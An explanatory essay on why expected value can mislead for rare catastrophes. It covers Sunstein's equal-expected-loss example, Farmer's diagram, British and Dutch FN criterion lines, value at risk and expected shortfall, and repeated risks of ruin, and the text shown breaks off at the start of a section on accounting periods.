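# Rare Catastrophes and Frequent Small Harms: When Expected Value Misleads

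## How can two risks with the same expected loss be different?

Risk analysis studies how likely harmful events are and how much harm they would do. Governments use it to decide which dangers to reduce first, and insurers use it to set premiums. Analysts usually compare dangers by their expected loss, which is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007), many analysts have used "risk" to mean expected loss since the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and some accept no other meaning.

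In a 2007 book, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave an example that challenges this practice. He imagined three environmental problems and a government able to eliminate all of them at a given cost. The economists Rheinberger and Treich quote the passage in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (2016). The labels in the table are added here for convenience.

| Problem | What may happen | Arithmetic | Expected deaths |
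|---|---|---|---|
| Remote | One chance in a million that 200 million people die, otherwise nobody | 0.000001 × 200,000,000 | 200 |
| Coin-toss | A 50% chance that 400 people die, otherwise nobody | 0.5 × 400 | 200 |
| Certain | 200 people die | 1 × 200 | 200 |

A government that considered only expected deaths would pay the same to remove any of these risks. Sunstein thinks it should not treat them as equal. He argues that the social harm of losing 200 million people, about two thirds of the US population at the time, is much more than a million times that of losing 200. He would address the remote risk of 200 million deaths first, but he worries that real officials would leave it until last.

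There is also an intuitive case for spending the money on the certain problem. That saves 200 people, whereas the odds are 999,999 to 1 that spending it on the remote problem will save nobody.

The three problems are different even though they have the same expected loss. For this reason, the engineers Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to the formula "probability times consequence" and proposed "probability and consequence" instead. They define a risk as a list of things that can go wrong, with the probability of each and the damage it would do. Adding up the probabilities, starting from the worst outcome, gives a curve showing the chance of a loss at least as large as any given size. The FN curves that safety regulators draw for fatal accidents are similar. The expected loss is only the mean of the distribution this curve describes, and very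 different distributions can have the same mean. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, still describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes.

### The basic terms

People use the word "probability" for two things, which Kaplan and Garrick separate. They use "frequency" for the result of repeated trials, such as the share of mornings on which a bus comes late, and "probability" for a degree of confidence, which a person can also have about something that will happen once or never. They measure confidence by comparing it with a lottery draw. Someone who puts the probability of a horse winning at 0.632 is exactly as confident of that as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower from a well-mixed basket of 1,000. We can give both a frequency and a probability for a late bus, but only a degree of confidence for Sunstein's remote problem.

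Expected value is the sum of each outcome's size multiplied by its probability. A raffle ticket with a 1 in 100 chance of winning $500 has an expected value of $5, though it pays either $500 or nothing.

Expected utility is calculated like expected value, but it uses how good or bad each outcome is, which need not be proportional to the outcome's size. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person values a 50% chance of €100 no more than a certain €30, so €100 is worth at most twice as much to them as €30. Each extra euro matters less to this person the more they have, which makes them risk-averse about money. For the same reason, a household may sensibly pay $1,200 a year to insure against fires that cost it $1,000 a year on average.

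A mean-preserving spread makes outcomes more extreme without changing their expected value, as doubling the stake on a fair coin toss does. Rheinberger and Treich illustrate it with the US President and Vice President, who do not fly together. Suppose every flight has a 1% chance of a fatal crash, an unrealistically high rate. If the two share a plane, there is a 1% chance that both die. If they take separate planes, there is a 1.98% chance that exactly one dies and a 0.01% chance that both do. The expected number of deaths is 0.02 either way. Sharing a plane is the more spread-out choice because it makes it more likely that nobody dies and a hundred times more likely that both die.

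Catastrophe aversion means that, when two risks have the same expected number of deaths, you prefer the one whose possible death tolls are less spread out. The opposite preference can also be reasonable. Rheinberger and Treich quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1968 imagined a family of four that must fly, with a choice of four aircraft, one of them defective. If the defective plane is sure to crash and they take one plane each, exactly one of them will die. If they all take the same plane, there is a one in four chance that all die and a three in four chance that nobody does. Each person's chance of dying is the same either way, but flying together nearly eliminates the chance that any of them will be left to grieve, and Schelling thought society should encourage families to do it. A preference about spread therefore depends on how the deaths would affect those left behind. The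 surveys of public attitudes that Rheinberger and Treich review are, if anything, evidence against catastrophe aversion.

Formally, if d and d′ are two distributions of deaths with the same mean, d is more catastrophic than d′ if E[f(d)] ≤ E[f(d′)] for every concave function f, that is, every function whose graph never bends upward. This is stricter than comparing variances (the variance is the average squared distance from the mean). For example, the coin-toss problem has the same mean, 200 deaths, as a hazard that kills 190 people 99% of the time and 1,190 people 1% of the time. The coin-toss problem has about four times the variance, but the other hazard has a far worse worst case. Comparing variances would rank the coin-toss problem as more catastrophic, while the formal definition doesn't rank either above the other. That seems right, since a sensible person could consider either one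 worse.

Tails describe how a distribution behaves at its extremes. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, contrast body weight with wealth. Body weight has a thin tail, so adding the heaviest person alive to a crowd of a thousand hardly changes the total. Wealth has a fat tail, which means the largest single event can dominate the total. If the richest person alive joined the crowd, that person would own nearly all of its money. Heart attacks have a thin tail in time, so no single day will ever account for 99% of a year's cases.

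Localised harm, such as a blown fuse in one kitchen, does not raise the chance of harm elsewhere. Systemic harm spreads through connections, so many losses occur together, as when a failure cascades through a power grid and blacks out a region.

A loss is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state, as when a garage repairs a dented car, and irreversible if nobody can, as when family photographs burn. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, Sunstein (2018) adds losses for which something can be done, but not enough.

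Ruin is a loss from which a person, firm or society cannot recover and which leaves them no further choices. The standard example is a gambler who has lost everything and can no longer bet. Mathematicians model ruin as an absorbing barrier, a level at which a process stops permanently.

The worst disasters are often irreversible, ruinous and systemic all at once, but a loss can have one of these properties without another. Losing photographs in a fire is irreversible, for example, but it ruins nobody. A regional blackout is systemic but ends when power is restored.

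### When the average is a good guide

Expected values work well for most hazards that officials deal with. *Critical Views on the Application of Some Methods for Evaluating Accident Probabilities* (Beninson and Lindell, 1980) gives traffic accidents and cases of disease as examples. An authority that knows the expected number of accidents or cases can use it to plan hospital beds, because the actual number will be close.

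The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) measures how far outcomes typically fall from the mean. If an event has a small probability P in each of N independent trials, the standard deviation of the total loss, divided by the expected total loss, is about 1/√(NP), where NP is the expected number of events. If a country's expected number of house fires is 10,000 a year, the actual number will usually be within a percent or two of that, but in a town where the expected number is ten, it will often be off by a third.

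Beninson and Lindell, who worked in radiation protection, then applied the same formula to a nuclear accident. A German safety study had considered an accident with a collective radiation dose (the sum of the doses to everyone exposed) of 420 million man-rem. The probability was about 2 in 100 billion per reactor per year. This gives an expected dose of 0.008 man-rem and a standard deviation about 220,000 times as large. Even for 25 reactors over 30 years, the ratio is about 8,000. The actual dose will be either zero or 420 million man-rem, so it will never equal the expected value. The same formula gives Sunstein's remote problem a standard deviation of 200,000 deaths, a thousand times its mean.

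Their conclusion that the expected value is useless for comparisons at such low probabilities goes a little further than the numbers justify. The numbers show that 0.008 man-rem is not a forecast. But a government choosing between two safety programmes still has to rank them, and it cannot do that from a large standard deviation alone.

What the routine cases have in common can be put as four conditions.

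1. There are many cases, and they are independent. One house fire does not make a fire across the country more likely, so good and bad luck cancel out. If instead a thousand people each face a 1% chance of death from a single shared cause, the expected toll is still ten, but the actual toll is either zero or a thousand.
2. Each loss is small beside the whole. To an insurer with a million policies, one burnt house is a rounding error, and over such small changes utility is nearly proportional to money. The same fire may take most of what the household owns, which is why the household buys the policy and the insurer can afford to sell it.
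3. People can make the losses good. Builders replace the house, and next year the town faces the same odds from the same position. For deaths this is true only in a limited sense. Nobody can restore a person killed on the road, but the society carries on and can still change its road rules.
4. Data are plentiful. Long records turn a guess into a frequency. They also expose mistakes: if the fire estimate is wrong by a factor of two, the insurer will find out within the year.

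Taleb and colleagues, otherwise severe critics of cost-benefit analysis, accept it when harm is localised and past data make the risk easy to calculate. A miscalculation in such cases can do only limited damage.

If the certain problem is a pollutant that kills 200 people a year out of a large population, it meets the conditions about as well as any deadly hazard can. The remote problem meets none of them, because it is a single event that would kill most of a nation, nobody could undo the damage, and there is no record to learn from. If its true probability were ten times the estimate, people would very likely see no sign of the error in centuries of experience.

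### Three complaints that sound alike

People who say that expected value misleads about catastrophes may mean quite different things, and the remedies differ accordingly.

Some people who say expected value misleads mean that people calculate it badly. Suppose that each year there is a one-in-a-million chance of a catastrophe that would kill 200 million people. The expected loss is 200 deaths a year, but the chance of getting through a whole century without any of these deaths is 99.99%. An official who averaged the records from such a century would put the expected loss at zero, because the records cover too short a period. Leaving out a disaster's later effects, such as deaths after a country's hospitals and food supply have failed, also makes the estimate wrong. Rheinberger and Treich quote Sunstein's suspicion that many people show little concern about global warming partly because they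 neglect improbable, very harmful risks. If miscalculation is the whole complaint, there is nothing wrong with expected value itself, and people only need to calculate it properly.

A different objection, and Sunstein's main one, is that lives or money are the wrong thing to add up. Suppose that losing 200 million people is five million times as bad as losing 200. Then a one-in-a-million chance of the larger loss has five times the expected badness of a certain loss of 200, and preventing it should come first. Sunstein wants cost-benefit analysis to give catastrophic losses extra weight, but he can still multiply that weight by probabilities, so one can reject expected value in lives and still accept expected utility.

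The most radical complaint is that expected utility also leaves something out, even when every outcome is assigned its proper badness. Examples meant to show this need checking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a one in 1,000 chance that one person dies with a one in 100,000 chance that fifty people die. The expected deaths are 0.001 and 0.0005. If all deaths count equally and simply add up, the risk to the fifty has the higher expected utility, so someone who prefers the other risk in order to avoid the bigger disaster violates expected utility theory. But this result depends on adding up the deaths. If fifty deaths are more than a hundred times as bad as one, the cautious choice has the higher expected utility. There may be good reasons not to count deaths that way, but they would be reasons about the value of lives, not about expected utility.

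The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson raises an objection that no such adjustment answers. His *Seven Myths of Risk* (2000) lists among the myths the view that we should judge the severity of risks by probability-weighted averages of their outcomes. He points out that people take risks, run them or impose them on others, and that it makes a big difference whether I risk my own life or somebody else's to earn myself a fortune. Consent, intention and fairness all affect whether a risk is acceptable, and none of them is a probability or the size of a loss. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia, Hansson argues that even describing outcomes so fully that a violated right counts as part of the harm would miss the wrong of imposing the risk, which is present even when a brick thrown from a roof hits nobody.

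If Hansson is right, an average is an incomplete guide to any risk, large or small. It does not follow that catastrophes deserve extra weight. His own example of an unfair risk is a routine hazard, a polluting factory whose neighbours bear the whole health burden and get a much smaller share of the profits. Treating catastrophes specially, whether through a precautionary principle or a heavier weight on large losses, requires a separate argument.

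## How do regulators, engineers and insurers treat rare disasters?

Safety engineers gave large accidents extra weight long before anyone had a settled argument for doing so. The best-known early example is a diagram that the British nuclear safety expert F. R. Farmer presented in Vienna in 1967. Regulators of chemical plants later drew similar limits for accidents that kill many people, and insurers and banks developed their own measures of the worst losses.

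### Farmer's diagram

Before Farmer, authorities chose reactor sites by simple rules, such as building more than 50 km from any town, and tested designs against a fixed list of accidents. Wellock (2021), in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, recounts that Farmer found this approach arbitrary. He wanted engineers to consider a range of accidents, each with a probability and consequences. He measured the consequences in curies (a unit of radioactivity) of iodine-131 released.

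Each accident is a point on Farmer's diagram. One axis shows the size of the release, and the other shows its probability, expressed as one such accident in a given number of reactor-years. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. Momal (2014), in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, describes two lines that Farmer drew. On the simpler line, probability times release is constant, so an accident that releases 100 times as much must be 100 times rarer. This line has a slope of −1, and under it accidents with the same expected release count as equal.

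Farmer recommended a steeper line. *On the Development of Quantitative Risk Acceptance Criteria*, a 1980 review by Griesmeyer and Okrent, gives its slope as −1.5, so an accident 100 times as large must be 1,000 times rarer. According to Wellock, Farmer made the line steeper because he believed that the public minded one large accident more than many small ones. Later British papers, including one that Farmer co-wrote, returned to a slope of −1.

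Momal turns the steeper line into a formula for how much a risk should count. An accident with probability p and size x gets the value

V = p^0.66 × x

instead of p × x. This multiplies the expected loss by about 10 if the accident has a probability of one in 1,000, by about 100 at one in a million and by about 1,000 at one in a billion. In Momal's example, an accident would cost 100 billion and has a probability of one in a million per year. Its expected cost is 100,000 a year, but the formula gives 10 million. If engineers then make the accident ten times less likely, the expected cost falls to 10,000 while the formula's value falls only to about 2.1 million. The safer the plant becomes, the more each remaining unit of expected loss counts, which Momal admits may look odd.

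Momal argues that Farmer's approach goes beyond expected utility, which can give large losses extra weight but always treats half the probability as half the risk. The diagram alone doesn't show that it does, because if p^0.66 × x is constant along a line, p × x^1.5 is approximately constant too. The second formula is an ordinary expected utility in which large releases count more than in proportion to their size. It also seems closer to what Farmer had in mind, since he was worried about large accidents.

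The two formulas rank single accidents identically, but they can disagree when an analyst adds accidents up. Suppose the analyst splits a one-in-a-million accident into ten equally likely versions, one for each pipe that could break first, all with the same release. Each version has a probability of one in ten million. The split leaves the total of p × x^1.5 unchanged but more than doubles the total of p^0.66 × x, even though the plant is the same.

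Momal also tried to find out whether nuclear safety professionals share Farmer's attitude. He wrote the formula more generally as p^(1−a) × x, where a is 0 for someone who goes by expected loss and 0.33 for Farmer. He then asked colleagues at IRSN, the French nuclear safety institute, what number they would divide an accident's probability by to divide its risk by 2, 3, 5 and 10. For halving the risk, an answer of 2 implies an a of 0, and an answer of 4 implies an a of 0.5. They answered once for a severe accident with a controlled release and once for a major accident on the scale of Fukushima.

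Momal received 37 questionnaires. Eleven respondents had *a* = 0 for both accidents, and another eight had *a* = 0 for the severe accident only. The other answers averaged between 0.4 and 0.45 for the severe accident and above 0.6 for the major one. Momal takes this as support for Farmer.

The survey is weak support. The respondents all came from one institute, had just heard a talk on the cost of nuclear accidents and had five to ten minutes to answer. Many felt they were taking a school test and looked for a rule, such as copying the number in the question, squaring it or multiplying it by ten. Nobody had a small positive a, such as 0.05, although one would expect some such values if the answers measured a matter of degree. The questionnaire also left "risk" undefined, so some answers may show what people mean by the word rather than what they would spend on prevention. Momal concludes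 that face-to-face interviews would work better. He had tried the questions on four colleagues that way, and their averages were 0.35 and 0.41.

### How FN curves and criterion lines work

Many safety rules limit the chance that any one person dies. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), for example, treats an imposed risk of death above one in 10,000 per year as unacceptable for members of the public. Such a rule can't control disasters by itself. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, an article on Dutch flood policy, points out that everyone near a plant may face a low risk even though a single accident could kill many of them. Regulators therefore also use FN curves to look at how many people could die together.

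An imaginary chemical plant has three possible accidents, which would kill 1, 10 and 100 people. An analyst draws its FN curve as follows.

1. Estimate how often each accident happens. Here the frequencies are 0.004, 0.0004 and 0.00002 a year.
2. Starting from the worst accident, add the frequencies up. The result, F(N), is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people or more.
3. Plot F(N) against N on logarithmic scales. The curve is a staircase that goes down to the right.
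4. Draw a criterion line on the same graph and check whether any part of the curve lies above it.

Step 2 is the main difference from Farmer's diagram. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986) showed that Farmer's line is a probability density, which describes how probability is spread over accidents of different sizes, while an FN curve is cumulative, so equal slopes on the two graphs mean different things. Cumulating also stops people from cheating by splitting one accident into ten versions, since the split leaves F(N) unchanged.

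A criterion line has the form C/N^α, where N is the number of deaths, C is the highest frequency allowed for accidents that kill at least one person, and α sets the steepness. Accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if the slope is −1, and a hundred times rarer if it is −2. *Safety Standards*, a chapter of TU Delft's online engineering textbook, calls the gentler line risk-neutral and the steeper one risk-averse.

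The British criterion began as a single point. In HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, an accident that kills 50 people or more at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. HSE derived this from Canvey Island, a cluster of industrial installations on the Thames. Parliament had discussed reports on the danger to residents, and ministers had judged the risk just tolerable after improvements. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for its inspectors, extended the point to a line with a slope of −1. (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", and COMAH is the set of British regulations on major accident hazards.) Since 50 × 1/5,000 is 0.01, the line sets the limit at 0.01/N per year for accidents that kill N or more people.

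The Dutch criterion for hazardous sites is 0.001/N². The authorities developed it for filling stations that sell liquefied petroleum gas and later applied it to all sites covered by the European directive on major accidents. The table compares both lines with the imaginary plant.

| Deaths, N | Accidents a year that kill exactly N | F(N) | British line, 0.01/N | Dutch line, 0.001/N² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
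| 1 | 0.004 | 0.00442 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.00042 | 0.001 | 0.00001 |
| 100 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 |

The plant stays below the British line at every death toll, but it exceeds the Dutch line by a factor of about 4 at one death, 42 at ten and 200 at a hundred. At 50 deaths, HSE allows one accident in 5,000 years, while the Dutch line allows one in 2.5 million.

A Dutch advisory committee on flood defences supplied a possible rationale for squaring the number of deaths. It proposed a national limit on the expected number of deaths per year plus three standard deviations. A 0.01 chance of one death and a 0.0001 chance of 100 deaths both have an expected value of 0.01, but their standard deviations are about 0.1 and 1, so the committee's totals are 0.31 and 3.01. For a rare accident with probability p that kills N people, the standard deviation is close to N√p.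 Keeping N√p below a fixed limit means keeping p below some constant divided by N², which is a line with a slope of −2 on logarithmic axes. With 1,000 independent sites and a national limit of 3, the formula gives the Dutch constant of 0.001.

The limit of 3, however, depends on a "policy factor" for how voluntary and beneficial the activity is, and other choices would give a different limit. The Dutch government also did not treat large accidents the same way everywhere. In *How safe is safe enough?*, Jongejan (2008) found that the government's criterion for industrial sites gave extra weight to deaths in large accidents, while the cost-benefit analyses for its flood defences counted every death equally.

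The legal position in 2026 is less definite than the numbers. On a page updated on 30 June 2025, HSE directs readers to the National Archives for the 2001 document and says it is republishing the framework online without intending to change its principles. The 50-death criterion presumably still stands, though HSE always called its criteria guidelines rather than rigid benchmarks, and it has withdrawn the inspectors' guidance that extended the point into a line. The Dutch line was never an absolute limit. Authorities may let a site exceed it, but they have to justify the risk whether the site is above or below the line. Since January 2024 a new Dutch planning law has put more emphasis on zones around hazardous sites where people need protection, so the line is best taken as the classic Dutch criterion rather than current law.

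### What a criterion line misses

Høj shows in *F-N Criterion lines* that systems that just touch a line of slope −1 can have different expected numbers of deaths, even though frequency times deaths is the same at every point on the line. Take the line 0.01/N, which the British guidance used. A system with only one possible accident, which kills N people at a frequency of 0.01/N, has 0.01 expected deaths a year whatever N is. A system with accidents of every size, whose curve follows the line from one death to 1,000, has more.

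The expected number of deaths is the sum of F(N) over all N, because an accident that kills five people adds its frequency to F(1), F(2), F(3), F(4) and F(5). For the second system, the sum is

0.01 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000) ≈ 0.075.

Both systems just meet the criterion, yet the second kills 7.5 times as many people on average. With a slope of −2, the gap can be far wider: if one system follows the line 0.001/N² up to 1,000 deaths and another touches it only at 1,000, the first kills about 1,600 times as many people on average.

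In *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, Evans and Verlander (1997) raised the more serious objection that the lines give inconsistent results. They scored a system by the largest ratio of its FN curve to the criterion line at any number of deaths. A score of 1 means that the system is just tolerable, and a higher score means that it is intolerable. They required that two systems that are each just tolerable should also be just tolerable together, when judged against the sum of their separate allowances.

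*FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (Evans and Høj, 2023) gives a case in which this fails. The criterion line is 1/N. One system has accidents that kill 10 people at a frequency of 0.1 a year, and the other has accidents that kill 100 people at 0.01 a year. Each scores 1, since 0.1 × 10 = 1 and 0.01 × 100 = 1. Their combined allowance is 2/N. Accidents that kill at least 10 people happen 0.11 times a year against an allowance of 0.2, a ratio of 0.55. Accidents that kill at least 100 happen 0.01 times a year against an allowance of 0.02, a ratio of 0.5. The combined system scores 0.55, the higher of the two ratios, and looks comfortably safe although neither system has changed.

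The problem gets worse if every accident in the example becomes 50% more frequent. Each system then scores 1.5, which is clearly intolerable, but the combination scores 0.825 and passes. This happens because a system's score depends only on the accident size at which it does worst against the limit. The two systems do worst at different sizes, so when they are combined, each one's high risk at one size is offset by the other's low risk at that size.

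The British and Dutch criteria apply to one site at a time, so a regulator could reply that nobody adds allowances together in practice. But the number of allowances then depends on what counts as one site. A company that could register its chemical complex as two sites would get two allowances. HSE counts all the chemical units that one company controls within a site boundary as a single activity, and does the same for a whole cross-country pipeline or a railway line that carries dangerous goods. Any such boundary is partly conventional, and under a criterion line, where the boundary is drawn can determine whether a risk is tolerable.

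Evans and Verlander proposed limiting expected disutility instead, which is expected utility applied to harm. The regulator decides how bad an accident with N deaths is, and expected disutility is the sum of each accident's frequency times its badness. Because these sums add across systems, two systems that just meet their own limits always just meet the combined limit. The measure allows for catastrophe aversion, since badness can grow faster than the number of deaths, but the regulator must state how strong that aversion is.

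For systems with a single size of accident, a slope of −2 amounts to making badness proportional to the square of the number of deaths. Høj calculates that if preventing one death is worth 7 million Swiss francs, an accident that kills 100 people counts as a loss of 70 billion francs, although the deaths at their ordinary value come to only 0.7 billion. An accident that kills 1,000 counts as about 7 trillion. With a slope of −3 it would count as 7,000 trillion, while Høj puts the world's yearly output at less than 100 trillion. He recommends that analysts estimate the indirect consequences of large accidents explicitly instead of changing the slope to account for them. Someone could still hold that mass deaths are bad in a way that no list of consequences captures, but it is hard to believe that anyone who chose a slope of −2 had these amounts in mind.

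### Why regulators kept the lines

HSE knew of the drawbacks in 2001, but it kept FN curves "in the absence of much else". It considered them a helpful tool "if used sensibly", and valued them for comparing industrial accidents with the natural disasters that society has to live with anyway. It also pointed out that adding up or comparing different risks may require weights on which nobody agrees, such as how much a child's death should count relative to an old person's. This is a problem for expected disutility, which requires weights. A criterion line hides the same problem, because its slope already contains a weight for large accidents.

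HSE also had a reason to use Canvey Island rather than a formula, because elected politicians had looked at the risk there and accepted it. Their decision is a reasonable basis for a limit on similar sites, but it covers only one case at one time. HSE warned that the criterion might not be valid for a burst dam or a crush in a stadium.

In the withdrawn British guidance, HSE moved part of the way towards Evans and Verlander. It told inspectors to prefer the expected number of deaths, because researchers had recently questioned giving large accidents explicit extra weight. HSE's limit was 75,000, evidently in millionths of a death per year. That would be 0.075 deaths a year, the same figure Høj obtained by adding up everything under the line. A site with a single possible accident that just touched the line would have 0.01 expected deaths a year, well within the new limit.

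Large accidents can still get extra weight when regulators weigh a safety measure's cost against its benefit. British law requires companies to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which HSE takes to mean adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports* quotes guidance, since withdrawn, that judgements about gross disproportion should reflect the possibility of "large numbers of people being killed in one go". That guidance mentioned a suggested upper limit of ten for the ratio of cost to benefit, a far milder weight than a slope of −2 implies for an accident with 100 deaths. In a review published in *Valuation of health and safety benefits* (Chilton, Jones-Lee and colleagues, 2007), a report for HSE, Michael Spackman suggests that the scale of accidents may matter to people as citizens without being central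 when they think of their own safety.

All of these criteria also depend on estimated frequencies, which can be very uncertain. Wellock describes a dispute that began in 1969 over the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance. General Electric, which built reactors, put it below one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. In the Netherlands, the calculated risk around an industrial site could vary by orders of magnitude depending on the model and the analyst's judgement. The authorities therefore prescribed a single model, which makes permits more consistent, though the estimates may still be wrong.

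### Measuring only the worst cases

Besides using a criterion line, analysts can keep a rare disaster from being hidden in an average by averaging the worst cases separately. The systems engineer Yacov Haimes used the phrase "fallacy of the expected value" for the mistake of letting one number represent both frequent small losses and rare enormous ones. He and Eric Asbeck proposed a remedy in *The Partitioned Multiobjective Risk Method* (1984). The analyst divides the possible losses into ranges, typically one for frequent small losses, one for moderate losses and one for rare severe losses. The analyst then calculates a conditional expectation for each range, which is the average loss given that the loss falls in that range. Decision-makers see these figures alongside the overall average and the cost of each option.

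Suppose two designs for a flood defence cost the same. With design A, the average damage is 1 million in the mildest 90% of years, 10 million in the next 9% and 20 million in the worst 1%. With design B, the averages are 0.5 million, 5 million and 110 million. The expected damage is 2 million a year for both, but design B halves the average damage in the mildest 99% of years and makes it 5.5 times as high in the worst 1%.

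The method shows the trade-off between the designs, but the people in charge still have to choose one by deciding how much ordinary damage they would accept for a milder worst case. The results also depend on where the analyst sets the boundaries between ranges. If the last range covers the worst 5% of years, and damage is the same in all the moderate years, the averages for that range are 12 million and 26 million, and design B looks much less alarming.

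Finance and insurance use two related measures. Value at risk is the level that a firm's losses have a stated probability, such as 99%, of not exceeding. Expected shortfall is the average loss in a stated share of the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. It is one of Haimes's conditional expectations, with the boundary set by probability.

Value at risk and expected shortfall can rank the same two risks in opposite orders. A certain loss of 1 million a year and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of losing 1,000 million both have an expected annual loss of 1 million. For the certain loss, the 99% value at risk and the 99% expected shortfall are both 1 million. For the rare loss, the 99% value at risk is zero, since the firm loses nothing in 99.9% of years. The worst 1% of years includes the 0.1% in which the firm loses 1,000 million and another 0.9% in which it loses nothing, so the 99% expected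 shortfall is 0.1/1 × 1,000 million = 100 million. The rare loss is therefore safer than the certain one when measured by value at risk, but a hundred times worse when measured by expected shortfall.

Sunstein's three problems, each with 200 expected deaths, show how much the results differ between the measures in this section. The rows use different scales, so values can only be compared within a row.

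| Measure | Remote: one in a million, 200 million deaths | Coin-toss: 50%, 400 deaths | Certain: 200 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Frequency × deaths (slope −1) | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Frequency × deaths² (slope −2) | 40 billion | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Momal's version of Farmer's rule | about 20,000 | about 250 | 200 |
| 99% value at risk | 0 | 400 | 200 |
| 99% expected shortfall | 20,000 | 400 | 200 |

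A regulator using the Dutch slope would treat the remote problem as a million times worse than the certain one. Under both Momal's rule and expected shortfall, it would be about a hundred times worse, although the two agree only by coincidence for these particular numbers. Value at risk leaves it out.

Expected shortfall gives losses in the tail more weight than ordinary losses, but it gives the worst of them no extra weight beyond their size. Once a disaster is rare enough to fit inside the worst 1% of outcomes, its contribution to the measure depends only on its probability multiplied by its size. A one-in-10,000 chance of losing 10,000 million therefore has the same 99% expected shortfall, 100 million, as the one-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 million.

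Capital rules use both measures. Under Solvency II, the European Union's regime for insurers since 2016, a company must hold enough capital to cover its 99.5% value at risk over one year, so that it should fail in no more than about one year in 200. Switzerland's solvency test uses a 99% expected shortfall. In 1996 the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, based the capital for trading losses on a 99% value at risk. In 2016 it decided to switch to a 97.5% expected shortfall, although the European Union has postponed the change more than once. For losses that follow a bell curve, the two requirements are almost the same (2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations), so the change mainly affects banks whose losses have fatter tails.

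One argument for expected shortfall, like Evans and Verlander's objection to FN lines, concerns combining risks. Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999) argued in *Coherent Measures of Risk* that merging two portfolios should never require more capital than the two needed separately. Value at risk can break this rule. If six insurers each have an independent 1-in-1,000 chance of losing 1,000 million, each has a 99.5% value at risk of zero. If they merge, the chance of at least one loss is about 0.6%, and the value at risk rises to 1,000 million. Value at risk can therefore make dangerous portfolios look safe while they are separate, the reverse of the problem with FN lines, which can make two dangerous systems look safe when combined. The 99% expected shortfall is 100 million for each insurer and 600 million for the merged company, so merging leaves the total unchanged.

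Value at risk also gives firms a bad incentive. An insurer can collect premiums for covering a 1-in-1,000 disaster, and taken by itself that policy adds nothing to the firm's 99.5% value at risk. This may suit the shareholders, who can lose no more than they invested. If the insurer has 500 million in capital, they lose their whole investment whether the disaster costs 1 billion or 10 billion. Policyholders bear the extra loss, or taxpayers do if the government steps in. Expected shortfall at least takes the size of that loss into account.

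## What changes when a risk is taken again and again?

Regulators' safety limits and capital rules mostly apply to the risk over a single year, but a chemical site or an insurer that gets through one year runs the same risk again the next.

### How small risks add up

Suppose that each exposure to a hazard brings disaster with probability p. The chance of getting through one exposure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n if they are independent. The chance of at least one disaster is therefore

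1 − (1 − p)^n.

The table shows how this grows when p is one in 10,000.

| Exposures | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 6,931 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 46,050 | 99% |

Simply adding the risks would give 100% after 10,000 exposures. That is too high because it counts a history with two disasters twice.

The formula also applies to many hazards at the same time. If a country had 100 chemical sites, each exactly at the British limit of one accident with 50 or more deaths in 5,000 years, they would run for a total of 5,000 site-years over 50 years. The chance of at least one such accident in that time would be 63%. An insurer with a one-in-200 chance of failing each year, the limit under EU capital rules, would have a 22% chance of failing within 50 years.

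A country can recover from a chemical accident, and an insurance market can recover from a bankruptcy, but ruin is permanent. Taleb and colleagues argue that someone who keeps taking a tiny risk of ruin will eventually be ruined with probability 1. Taking the risk once may seem reasonable, but taking it once more then seems reasonable too. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable, and base a version of the precautionary principle on this.

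The argument is correct for a fixed risk that people take without end, but it fails if the risk falls fast enough. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on be the risks at successive exposures for someone who has survived so far. The chance of surviving forever is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

As long as no single risk is 100%, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the sum of all the risks is finite. For example, if the first risk is 1% and each later one is half the one before, the risks add up to 2%, and the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

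If the risk falls more slowly, ruin can still be certain. This happens when successive risks are 1%, half of 1%, a third of 1% and so on, because their sum grows without limit. But the chance of ruin would reach 50% only after nearly 10^30 exposures, so this certainty may have no practical importance.

The risk can also fall as people learn about it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a new technology is harmless and a 50% chance that it carries a one-in-10,000 risk of ruin every year. People's total chance of ruin never exceeds 50%, however long they use it. Each year they survive is slight evidence that the technology is harmless, and after 10,000 safe years the probability that it is harmless would be 73%.

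Even where ruin is certain in the end, the size of the risk still matters. A society with a 1% risk of ruin each year lasts about a century on average, while one with a yearly risk of one in 10,000 lasts about 10,000 years. Both are sure to end, but it would be odd to be indifferent between them. The argument does show that nobody can judge a small risk of ruin without asking how often they or their successors will take it. A society could, for example, limit its total risk over all future exposures and refuse further risks once it reached that limit.

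### Choosing the wrong accounting period

Calculating expected value over too short a period can also make a bad repeated risk look good. Suppose a society gains 100 units of value a year and will last for 1,000 years. A new activity would add 1 unit a year but carry a one-in-1,000 annual risk of ruin, which would wipe out that year's gain and all later ones.

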